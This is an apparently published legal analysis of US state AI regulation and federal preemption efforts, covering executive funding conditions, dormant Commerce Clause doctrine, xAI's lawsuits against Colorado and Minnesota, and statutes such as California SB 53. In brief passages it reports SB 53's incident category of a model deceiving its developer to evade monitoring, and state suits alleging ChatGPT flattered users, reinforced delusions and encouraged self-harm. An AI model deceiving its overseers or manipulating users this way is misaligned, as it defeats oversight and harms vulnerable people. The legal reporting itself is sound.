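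Trump's order applies to the broadband program that Congress created in 2021 to bring high-speed internet to places without it. The administration changed the program's rules in 2025, which lowered the cost of building networks and left some of the money unspent. The order would make states with laws on the Commerce list ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law," for "non-deployment funds," the money for purposes other than building networks.

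The condition is most vulnerable to the objection that states lacked clear notice. Congress did not mention AI laws in the 2021 statute, and the states had joined the program long before Trump signed the order. Commerce could reply that it has not yet released the leftover money and may set terms for it in advance, but it would still need to find that power in the statute. The order cites the part of the law on awarding and using the grants. That part gives Commerce some discretion over uses that serve the program's goals, but refusing to pay because a state regulates hiring software differs from choosing what the money may buy.

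The funding condition's link to the program's purpose is also weak. Trump seems to have anticipated this objection, because he required Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband construction and the AI applications that need fast networks. The connection was easier to see in *Dole*, where young people were driving across state lines to drink. Illinois's rule on recorded job interviews has no similar effect on whether a rural county gets fiber-optic cable.

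Coercion is the states' weakest argument. Colorado's entire allocation was about $830 million, roughly 2 percent of one year's state budget, and only the leftover part would be at risk. That amount is much closer to the highway money in *Dole* than to the Medicaid money in *NFIB v. Sebelius*.

Trump also told agencies to consider a similar condition for their discretionary grants, which they award by choice and not by a fixed formula. A state that had already passed a targeted law would have to promise not to enforce it while it received the money. Agencies have more freedom with these grants, but they still need authority from Congress for a condition, and how closely the condition relates to the grant's purpose would vary. A condition concerning a state's medical AI rules might be defensible on a grant for testing AI in hospitals, but it would be very hard to defend on a grant for repairing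 bridges. As of mid-June, the White House had given no indication that it had withheld money from any state over AI, according to ABC News.

### The White House's legislative framework

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress, which could do what the order cannot. He told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data center matters, or the state's own purchase and use of AI. On March 20, 2026, the White House published its recommendations, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. The White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose undue burdens and to rely on existing agencies instead of creating a new AI regulator.

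Under the framework, states would keep their traditional police power to enforce generally applicable laws against AI developers and users, including laws that prevent fraud and protect children and consumers. They would also keep their zoning authority over data centers and their rules on government use of AI. They could not regulate the development of AI, punish developers for what other people do with their models, or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it.

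The White House's proposed limit on burdening the use of AI could displace more state law on that use than the FRONTIER Act would. A state ban on racial discrimination by landlords would survive the limit, because it applies whether a person or a program chooses the tenants. Illinois's interview law, however, applies only when an employer uses AI to analyze a recording. An employer could argue that the law burdens a lawful activity, since a human interviewer may watch the same recording without the consent that the law requires. The FRONTIER Act would leave the Illinois law in place.

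Child safety raises a similar difficulty. Trump's order protects state child safety laws whether or not they apply generally, while the framework's police power exception covers generally applicable laws. A state law barring companies from offering romantic chatbots to minors would fit the order's exception more easily than the framework's. Congress would have to resolve that difference in a statute.

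According to Lowenstein Sandler's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026), the preserved laws are "still powerful" against AI companies. A state could sue a company that lied about its chatbot's safety, and a jury could make it pay. But the state could no longer require the company to test the model before releasing it, which is often the purpose of AI-specific laws.

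## How far a state AI law may burden business in other states

The Trump administration claims that some state AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily. This claim relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, under which a state may not discriminate against business from other states, directly control conduct that takes place entirely elsewhere, or impose a burden on interstate commerce that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits.

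Most state AI laws would probably survive all three tests. The laws most at risk are those that cover decisions made wholly in other states or force a developer to change its model nationwide. Even these might survive, because a 2023 Supreme Court decision made such challenges harder to win.

### Laws that favor local business

Courts are strictest with state laws that openly discriminate against out-of-state firms. The state must prove that it had a legitimate aim and no other reasonable way to achieve it, and states rarely succeed. A Texas law that required safety audits only of AI developers based outside Texas would almost certainly fail.

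Few state AI laws explicitly discriminate against out-of-state developers. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), who are critics of state regulation, make the same point about recent proposals in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* and so give the rule against discrimination little weight. They still worry that companies will lobby their home states for rules that smaller rivals elsewhere cannot afford. California's and New York's safety laws don't fit that concern well, because their main duties fall on the largest developers, most of which have their headquarters in California.

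A company could also argue that a law discriminates in practice because it affects only out-of-state companies. According to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in its suit against Colorado, none of the major firms selling AI to businesses has its headquarters in that state. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland (1978). Maryland had barred oil producers and refiners from running gas stations in the state and had none of its own, so the ban fell entirely on companies from elsewhere. The Court upheld the ban because other out-of-state companies could still sell gas in Maryland on the same terms as local ones.

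### The California pork case

In 2018 California voters approved Proposition 12. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from pigs if they or their mothers were kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around. California buys nearly all its pork from other states, so most of the farmers who had to change their methods were elsewhere. Two farm groups sued, alleging that compliance would raise the cost of producing a pig by about $13, or 9.2 percent, and cost the industry $290 million to $348 million. They did not claim that California was favoring its own farmers. The lower courts dismissed the suit before trial, and the Supreme Court affirmed 5 to 4 in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023).

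The groups first argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce in other states. They relied on Healy v. Beer Institute (1989), in which the Court struck down a Connecticut law that made beer shippers promise that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than in neighboring states. A brewer who wanted to cut prices in Massachusetts had to consider how the Connecticut law would apply. The Court's opinion used broad language about "the practical effect" of a state's rules.

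All nine justices in *Ross* refused to turn that language into a general rule. Justice Gorsuch read *Healy* and similar cases as applications of the ban on discrimination, and pointed out that in a national market many state laws, perhaps most, influence conduct in other states. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (Goldsmith and Volokh 2023) made a similar argument before the decision. A firm that sells in many states already has to learn and follow each state's tort, tax, health and privacy laws, and nobody thinks this makes them all invalid.

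The groups' other argument relied on Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), which held that an even-handed state law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bruce Church, a company that grew cantaloupes in Arizona, trucked them 31 miles to its packing plant in California. Arizona ordered the company to pack them in Arizona so that buyers would know the high-quality melons were grown there. The company would have had to build a second plant for about $200,000. The Court thought Arizona's interest in its reputation was too slight to justify that cost.

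The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how to apply that test to pigs:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is a state law almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere? | None | All nine |
| Can courts weigh a state's moral and health aims against the costs to business? | Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
| Had the farm groups alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Barrett, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
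| Should the suit continue? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett |

The groups lost because Justice Barrett, who agreed with the dissenters that they had described a substantial burden, did not think a court could weigh it against Californians' objections to cruelty. *Pike* balancing survives because six justices still accept it. Two of those six, Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, voted for California because they saw no substantial burden to weigh.

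No single reason for rejecting the *Pike* claim had five votes, so lower courts have to work out which one binds them. Under the usual rule, they follow the narrowest ground among the justices who supported the result. Goldsmith and Volokh conclude that the narrowest ground is the one Justices Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan shared, because it leaves the *Pike* test in place. The four reasoned that farmers could give all their pigs more space, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. Drawing on *Exxon*, they held that the dormant Commerce Clause does not protect a firm's preferred method of operation.

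### Conduct that takes place entirely elsewhere

The Court left room to challenge state laws that directly control deals made elsewhere by people with "no connection" to the state. In a footnote, Justice Gorsuch distinguished such laws from those that merely affect other states. His example was the Illinois law in Edgar v. MITE (1982), which let a state official block a takeover offer even if none of the shareholders lived in Illinois. He suggested that the structure of the Constitution, which makes the states equals, may forbid laws like this one even if the Commerce Clause does not.

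Some appeals courts have struck down laws that depended on where a person lived rather than where the transaction happened. California once required a royalty for the artist whenever a California resident resold a work of art, and the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2015 that the state could not apply this requirement to sales in New York. In Styczinski v. Arnold (2022), the Eighth Circuit ruled against Minnesota's regulation of precious-metal dealers because it covered sales to Minnesota residents no matter where in the world the sale took place.

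Both decisions came before *Ross*, but the Eighth Circuit reached a similar result afterwards. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), it ruled against a Minnesota limit on price increases for generic drugs. The limit applied to sales between manufacturers and wholesalers outside the state if the drugs later reached a Minnesota customer. The court held that *Ross* had not overturned the older cases on price control.

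Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group, draws a sensible rule for AI from these cases. A state has a fairly strong case for regulating AI that a company develops, deploys or sells there. North Dakota, for example, would have a much weaker case for regulating AI development everywhere based on its interest in safe AI. Most disputes will fall between these examples, with AI that is developed elsewhere but causes harm in the state, and the firm thinks it is too early to predict how courts will treat them.

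### The industry's case against state AI laws

The fullest arguments against state AI laws under the dormant Commerce Clause come from people with a stake in the outcome. Perault and Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, and write on behalf of what they call "Little Tech". Arnold & Porter's client, the American Innovators Network, lobbies for startups, though the firm's memo is more cautious and concedes several points to the states.

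Perault and Ramaswamy object most strongly to laws that apply to developers with no direct link to the state. The version of New York's RAISE Act that they examined covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". A Seattle company that never dealt with a New York customer could be liable because somebody else built a New York service on its model. A developer that publishes its model's parameters could forbid New Yorkers to use them, but people could easily ignore the ban.

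They also argue that startups lack the options the pork producers had, because a small company may be unable to build a separate product for one state and may have no customers willing to pay more. Documenting catastrophic risks may also take a company's staff away from ordinary safety problems that affect more people. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law which found that small companies lost 12 percent of their profits and large ones less than 5 percent.

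The argument about startups does not fit the laws that California and New York passed, because their main safety duties fall on the largest developers. The argument about reach is stronger. Arnold & Porter give the example of a state that regulates an AI tool whenever someone uses it there, even if the developer never sold it there. That developer could not avoid the law by leaving the state's market.

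The memo lists four situations in which a *Pike* claim has the best chance:

- The company cannot avoid the law by leaving the state's market.
- It cannot make a separate product for the state.
- It cannot pass the cost on to its customers.
- The law costs consumers in other states much more than consumers in the state itself.

Both documents misreport the vote in *Ross*. They say a majority found the burden on pork producers too small, but only four justices joined that conclusion, and Barrett disagreed with it. That mistake makes the industry's position look weaker than it is. Perault and Ramaswamy also write that the four dissenters would have invalidated Proposition 12. Those justices would only have sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider the *Pike* claim, so the dissent helps AI companies less than Perault and Ramaswamy suggest.

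Kevin Frazier and Antoine Langrée argue that laws on model training bring a state's own residents only diffuse benefits. This matters under *Pike*, which weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. It is the critics' best argument against laws on catastrophic risk, because it would apply even to the largest companies.

### Whether an online service can tell states apart

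Many early internet cases assumed that no website could obey one state's law without changing what everyone saw. In American Libraries Association v. Pataki (1997), a federal judge struck down New York's ban on sending minors sexual material online that the law considered harmful to them. She reasoned that anything posted online was available everywhere, so New York's rule would in effect bind people in states that had made different choices. Two years later, in ACLU v. Johnson, the Tenth Circuit ruled against a similar New Mexico law. That decision matters for AI because the Tenth Circuit also covers Colorado and Utah.

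Websites can now usually estimate which state a visitor is in, and companies already use location to choose advertisements, detect fraud and vary prices. Goldsmith and Volokh (2023), in *State Regulation of Online Behavior*, argue that the validity of a state's internet law should generally depend on how feasible it is to identify a visitor's state. In South Dakota v. Wayfair (2018), the Supreme Court let states make distant sellers collect sales tax, partly because software could handle the differences between states. In a 2014 case about captions for deaf viewers, the Ninth Circuit found that CNN could switch on captions for Californians and leave its site unchanged for everyone else.

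The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* uses this history to argue against the president's executive order. It says *Pataki* depended on a fact about 1997 technology that is no longer true, and that the Supreme Court recognized this change in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. If companies can adapt their services to each state, differences between state laws are not in themselves a constitutional injury.

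The essay is persuasive about chatbots and websites, but it goes too far in two places. *Paxton* was a First Amendment case, so it supports the argument about technology but does not settle any question about interstate commerce. The essay also says that state AI laws do not reach conduct wholly outside the state, but Colorado's 2024 act protected Colorado residents and did not clearly require them to be in Colorado.

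A 2026 ruling on a Utah pornography law shows where geolocation stops helping states. Utah requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and many Utahns evaded the checks with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides a user's location. The legislature responded by treating anyone physically in Utah as a Utah visitor, even if a VPN hid their location. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, sued. It could already block users who appeared to be in Utah, News From The States reports, but it objected that the new rule would force it to check the age of every visitor in the world, since any of them might be in Utah using a VPN.

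On September 24, Judge David Barlow blocked the new provision and left the rest of the age-check law in force (Mchunu 2026, *Age Verification Meets the Limits of Technology*). He based the ruling on the burden on interstate commerce (Fisher 2026, *Utah location verification law for porn sites is blocked*). The order is preliminary and the law does not concern AI, but this is the closest recent ruling to the AI disputes. The ruling also fits Goldsmith and Volokh's theory, which would uphold state internet laws that excuse companies that make reasonable efforts to keep forbidden content out of the state.

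An AI law could fail for the same reason if it punished a developer for every mistake about a user's location. A law that required only reasonable efforts would be much safer. In 2024, another judge in the same federal court had declined to block Utah's social media law on Commerce Clause grounds, although the First Amendment challenge succeeded (Goldman 2024, *Court Enjoins the Utah “Minor Protection in Social Media Act”*).

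### Whether a duty can stop at the state line

In practice, a state AI law's effect on other states depends on whether a company can comply for that state's residents only or must change the model for everyone. That depends on which part of the system the law affects. Developers train a model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples. When someone uses the model, the company can add hidden instructions to each question, called a system prompt, and run filters that check answers before the user sees them. A company can easily vary prompts and filters by state, but it can't easily do the same with training.

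A state disclosure requirement is usually easy to confine to that state. If a state requires chatbots to tell users that they are not talking to a person, a company can show the notice only to users there. A company cannot confine a published safety plan this way, because anyone can read it online, but people in Ohio lose nothing when a company publishes a plan to comply with New York law. Perault and Ramaswamy object that such a law makes a company in Seattle or Austin publish information about decisions it made at home. The law does have that effect outside New York, but after *Ross* such an effect alone does not invalidate a law. The First Amendment is probably a greater threat to disclosure laws than the Commerce Clause.

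A rule on outputs is also fairly easy to confine to one state when each answer is either allowed or forbidden. If a state barred chatbots from recommending drug doses without a warning, a developer could add an instruction for users in that state, or a filter that inserts the warning. The developer would have more trouble when a business customer buys access to the model and builds its own service, because the developer may not know where that service's users are. It could deal with much of this problem by contract, as suppliers of other products do.

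Some output rules are harder to satisfy with a filter. Bias in hiring, for example, usually shows up only across many decisions. A filter that checks one résumé summary at a time cannot detect whether the model ranks women lower than equally qualified men, so the developer might have to adjust the model itself. The developer could still try to limit the change to one state by using a system prompt or a separately fine-tuned version, but it would have to test whether that worked.

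A rule on training is the hardest to confine to one state. If a state barred developers from training on certain data, a company could not remove the data for that state's users alone. It would have to retrain the model for everyone, build a second model or withdraw from the state. The pig farmers had the same choices, so the rule would not automatically be invalid. But unlike a farmer, who can raise some pigs in larger pens, a developer cannot train part of a model differently for one state. The developer is more like the trucker in the Illinois mudflap case, who could not change his equipment at every border.

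Safety testing falls between these examples. A developer cannot test a model for Californians only, but testing does not change what users in other states receive unless the developer decides to fix something it finds. The burden is therefore mainly the cost of the tests, which hardly grows if several states accept the same ones. This makes a testing law easier to defend than a rule on training data.

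### A *Pike* comparison with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. A company sells a chatbot to 100 million Americans, 1 million of them in one state, and makes a profit of $5 a year on each customer. The state finds that the chatbot's advice on drug doses puts 200 residents in the hospital each year, at a cost of $10,000 each. A law that prevented these hospitalizations would save $2 million a year.

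Suppose the state requires a warning, and the company complies by using a filter for that state's users that costs $3 million a year. The burden is larger than the measured benefit, but the law would probably survive. Under *Pike*, a burden must be clearly excessive to invalidate a law, and the measured benefit counts hospital bills but not the patients' pain.

Suppose instead that the state bans medical text from the training data. Training a new model costs $80 million, and the new model gives worse answers about health to the 99 million customers in other states, who would each have paid $1 a year to avoid this. The first-year burden is $80 million plus $99 million, or $179 million, about 90 times the benefit. That burden looks clearly excessive.

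But the company could also leave the state and lose only $5 million a year in profit. If a court counts withdrawal as a real choice, as four justices did in *Ross*, the burden is $5 million and the law may well survive. If the company has published its model's parameters and cannot stop people in the state from using them, it cannot withdraw, and the burden remains $179 million.

Benefits are even harder to measure when a law aims to prevent a rare disaster. Suppose a safety law reduces the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000. The expected saving is $5 million a year nationwide, but a state with 1 percent of the population would get only $50,000 of it. On a literal reading of *Pike*, a court would count what the law costs people in other states and ignore what it saves them. That seems unfair to the state, but the Supreme Court has not said how to treat benefits that spread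 across the country.

A judge could not check the figure of 1 in 10,000 either, and would have to decide how far to trust the legislature. Even with reliable figures, the judge would have to compare money with health or morality. In *Ross*, Gorsuch repeated Justice Scalia's comparison with judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy." Sotomayor answered, correctly, that courts weigh unlike things in other areas of law. But judges who find the comparison uncomfortable have a reason to uphold the state's law, because the challenger must show that the burden is *clearly* excessive.

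### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI act has produced the most developed Commerce Clause challenge to a state AI law so far. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Attorney General Philip Weiser on April 9, 2026, before the act took effect. The act required developers of "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help make important decisions about jobs, loans, housing or medical care, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Each violation could cost $20,000. xAI has its headquarters in California and no offices in Colorado. Two of its six claims concerned interstate commerce, and the rest concerned free speech, vagueness and equal protection.

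The first commerce claim is that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states. The act protected any "consumer", defined as a Colorado resident, wherever that person was. xAI gives the example of a health care company with no presence in Colorado that uses Grok in its clinics. If a Colorado resident visited one of those clinics and Grok influenced a medical decision, xAI could be liable even though the decision was made outside Colorado.

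This is xAI's best argument, because the act resembled the Minnesota law on sales of precious metals. But the exception in *Ross* concerns people with "no connection" to the state, and the act applied only to developers doing business in Colorado, where xAI has many registered users. A court could also forbid Colorado to apply the act to decisions made elsewhere and leave the rest in force, which would give xAI much less than it wants.

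The other commerce claim asks for *Pike* balancing. xAI argues that the law's benefit was speculative because the legislature made no findings that AI systems discriminate, and that federal and Colorado law already prohibit discrimination. It weighs that benefit against the cost of changing Grok nationwide and perhaps retraining it. It also quotes Weiser, who called the law "really problematic" while urging legislators to revise it. Relying on *ACLU v. Johnson*, xAI compares AI to the internet, railroads and highways, which it thinks need a single set of national rules.

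The claim that Grok must change nationwide is the weakest part of xAI's case. xAI says it cannot meet the duty without altering the training data, the model's architecture or its fine-tuning. But in the same paragraph it cites research on reducing bias through system prompts, and elsewhere it explains that developers can add filters after training. Colorado could use those passages to argue that xAI can comply for Coloradans alone. xAI would then have to show that prompts and filters do not reduce bias enough, which is plausible but needs evidence.

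The Justice Department joined xAI's suit on April 24 under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives the federal government a right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important. The department argues in its complaint that Colorado's AI act pushed companies to adjust their AI systems by race and other characteristics, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The administration has therefore supported the suit without putting its own theory about interstate commerce before the judge.

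The parties almost immediately agreed to pause the case. On April 27, the court barred Weiser from enforcing the act, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, over violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The order also protects other companies.

Colorado repealed and replaced the act on May 14, and the new version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The April order also covers the new version, so its taking effect will not by itself allow the state to enforce it. Attorney General Weiser scheduled a hearing on proposed rules for October 26, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). Business groups then asked him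 to revise the rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Jena Griswold won the November election to succeed Weiser, so he will not be in office to defend the rules for long.

By mid-November the court's docket showed no request for an injunction and no ruling on any of xAI's claims. xAI will probably have to amend its complaint, because it challenges a law that Colorado has replaced. The extraterritoriality claim could carry over if the new law also protects Colorado residents wherever they are. The *Pike* claim will be harder to make to the extent that the new law requires notices instead of changes to a model.

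No court appears to have decided a Commerce Clause challenge to an AI law by early December 2026. xAI's other suit against a state will not produce such a ruling in its present form because it relies only on the First Amendment. It challenges Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of real people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. On September 4 the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI left out the Commerce Clause even though its appeal goes to the Eighth Circuit, which had ruled against Minnesota in the precious-metals and drug-price cases. xAI may have expected Minnesota to answer that a company can block such images for users in Minnesota alone.

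## State AI laws in practice and the patchwork they create

xAI had already blocked those images for users in Minnesota before the judge ruled, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. One state's law had changed the product for that state's users alone. Developers can't do that with every duty. A court order to stop training a model, for example, would stop it for everyone.

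### What the leading laws require

Six state laws cover most of the duties that a company with a nationwide chatbot now has to think about:

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| California's training-data law (AB 2013) | In force since January 1, 2026 | None of its own |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation |
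| Colorado SB 26-189 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, but the order in xAI's suit delays enforcement | $20,000 per violation |
| Illinois's AI therapy law | In force since August 2025 | $10,000 per violation |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | On hold since October 2, 2026 | $500,000 per access, download or use |

SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must:

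- publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new model that summarizes its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators;
- send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

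One kind of incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalize it for breaking its promises or misleading the public about them. The law doesn't set a level of safety that a model has to reach, so a company that promised little could comply more easily than one that promised a lot. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's sales.

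Under the act, California's emergency services office can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and developers can then choose to comply with the federal standard instead. California could thus give up its separate reporting system without Congress overriding it.

The training-data law reaches many more companies because it has no size threshold. According to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, it applies to generative AI released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians. Developers must describe their training data on their websites, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

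New York's RAISE Act started out quite different from California's SB 53. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered models that had cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments she signed in March as aligning the act with California's law. The final version uses California's definition of covered models (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

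The two laws still differ. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives 15 days. New York has also given its financial regulator broad power to write rules under the act, so the two laws could diverge again without a vote in either legislature.

Colorado has moved furthest from its original plan. Levi and Ghaemmaghami explain in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that SB 26-189 drops the duty of care and annual impact assessments required by the 2024 act, SB 24-205, and focuses on telling people about automated decisions. The new law applies when software materially influences a decision about someone's job, home, loan, insurance, education, health care or government benefits.

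The new act requires a developer to give business customers documentation on the software's intended uses, its known risks and the categories of personal data used to train it. A business that uses the software must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the software's role, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider the decision where that is commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 he must usually first give a company 60 days to fix a violation.

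Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars anyone from offering therapy to the public in Illinois through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, notes and drafting treatment plans that they then review, but the software may not conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The act exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, which leaves the status of a general chatbot unclear. If a user in Chicago tells a chatbot about her divorce and it responds with sympathy and advice, the company would say that it never offered therapy, but a regulator might disagree.

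Minnesota was the first state to ban nudification tools outright. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website or program from letting users turn a picture of an identifiable person into a realistic image of intimate parts that the original did not show. People in such images can sue for up to three times their losses. The ban exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill, so it generally does not cover conventional photo editors. It has no exception for people who consent to an image of themselves.

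### Lawsuits under general consumer law

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, without using an AI statute. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it. They say the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to hurt themselves or others.

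The legal claim is that OpenAI misled consumers about the product's safety, in violation of state consumer protection laws. OpenAI replies that it has parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

Seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Their suits conflict less with the Trump administration's position than they appear to, because the White House framework would let states keep enforcing general consumer law against AI companies. The suits also follow a strategy that won $942 million from Meta, which agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the OpenAI suits (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

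A damages award binds the company only in the case that produced it. Whether the company also changes its product in other states depends on costs. Suppose, to use invented figures, that juries in one state award $30 million a year over a feature that makes a chatbot act like the user's friend, and that removing the feature nationwide would lose the company $20 million a year in subscriptions. If a system prompt controls the feature, a separate version for that state might cost $2 million a year, and the company would remove the feature only there. If the feature comes from fine-tuning, maintaining a second model might cost $25 million a year, so removing the feature for everyone would be cheaper.

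The Supreme Court held in *BMW v. Gore* that a state may not punish a company for lawful sales elsewhere, but the company may still change those sales to save money. A first verdict may also attract suits in other states, which raises the expected cost of keeping the feature.

An injunction can have a more direct effect. A judge in Iowa could order OpenAI to show a warning only to Iowans. But OpenAI cannot stop developing a model for only one state, and some of the eight states' demands would restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless their makers can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. Florida, which sued in June, has since asked a judge to halt OpenAI's development of new models until it adopts more safeguards.

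On demands like these, a single state's win would be enough, even if OpenAI won in every other state. If nine judges decided independently and each had a 10 percent chance of ordering a halt, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61 percent. The real chance is probably lower, because judges read each other's decisions, appeals courts can suspend an order, and only some of the suits ask for this remedy.

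OpenAI would have a good objection to such an order, since the order would directly control work done entirely in other states. A judge could avoid most of that problem by instead forbidding OpenAI to offer an unproven model in Iowa. The company could then comply by withholding the model there, though nine such orders would cost it much more than one.

### Free speech in the courts

xAI has challenged three state AI laws, and free speech is central to two of the cases. (The third is its suit against Colorado, which also raises interstate commerce.) In *xAI v. Ellison*, the Minnesota case, the courts have so far avoided the free speech question. Governor Tim Walz signed the nudification ban on May 7, and xAI sued on July 27, five days before it took effect.

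Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a preliminary injunction on September 4. He reasoned that a company facing irreparable harm would have sued sooner, and he found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI had warned that the law would cost it money and users, but it had already changed Grok in Minnesota and could not show that large losses were likely soon. Five days later, Frank also refused to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026).

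On October 2, the Eighth Circuit suspended Minnesota's law barring "nudified" photos by granting xAI an injunction while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). No later ruling appears to have changed the injunction by early December.

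The order is hard to reconcile with the court's recent cases. In February, the Eighth Circuit declined to block Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, in a ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces. Minnesota cited that case to argue that even someone with a free speech claim must clearly show irreparable harm. Judges deciding whether to suspend a law during an appeal normally also consider who is likely to win, so the panel may have thought xAI's claim was strong, but it gave no reasons.

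When a court does reach the merits, it will have to decide whether Minnesota is regulating speech or a tool. xAI says that the ban restricts speech because of its content, covers some consensual images and makes a company liable for what users create in spite of its safeguards. Minnesota makes three main replies in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026):

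- xAI cannot assert its users' free speech rights, because it forbids users to make these images and has sued some who did.
- Providing an image generator is conduct. The state compares it to selling lock picks, which expresses nothing even if the buyer uses them to break into a bookstore.
- Even if speech is involved, the law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than it has to.

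The exemption for skilled users helps the state's case. An artist may paint the same image by hand without breaking the law, which suggests legislators were concerned with tools that let anyone make such images in seconds. But a judge must look at what the image shows to tell whether a tool violates the ban, so it is difficult to call the law content-neutral. The lack of a consent exception is also a problem because it is hard to say whom the state protects when an adult model asks for an altered picture of herself.

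xAI may still lose its challenge to the whole law. Under Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a company that wants a court to strike down an entire law on free speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Many applications of this ban are clearly legitimate, because the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children or obscenity. A court could uphold the ban and let someone who made consensual images challenge it separately.

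xAI sued over California's training-data disclosure law, arguing that it forces the company to speak and to reveal trade secrets. A federal district court refused to block the law, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit to affirm that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The state says the law advances "an important governmental interest" in informing the public.

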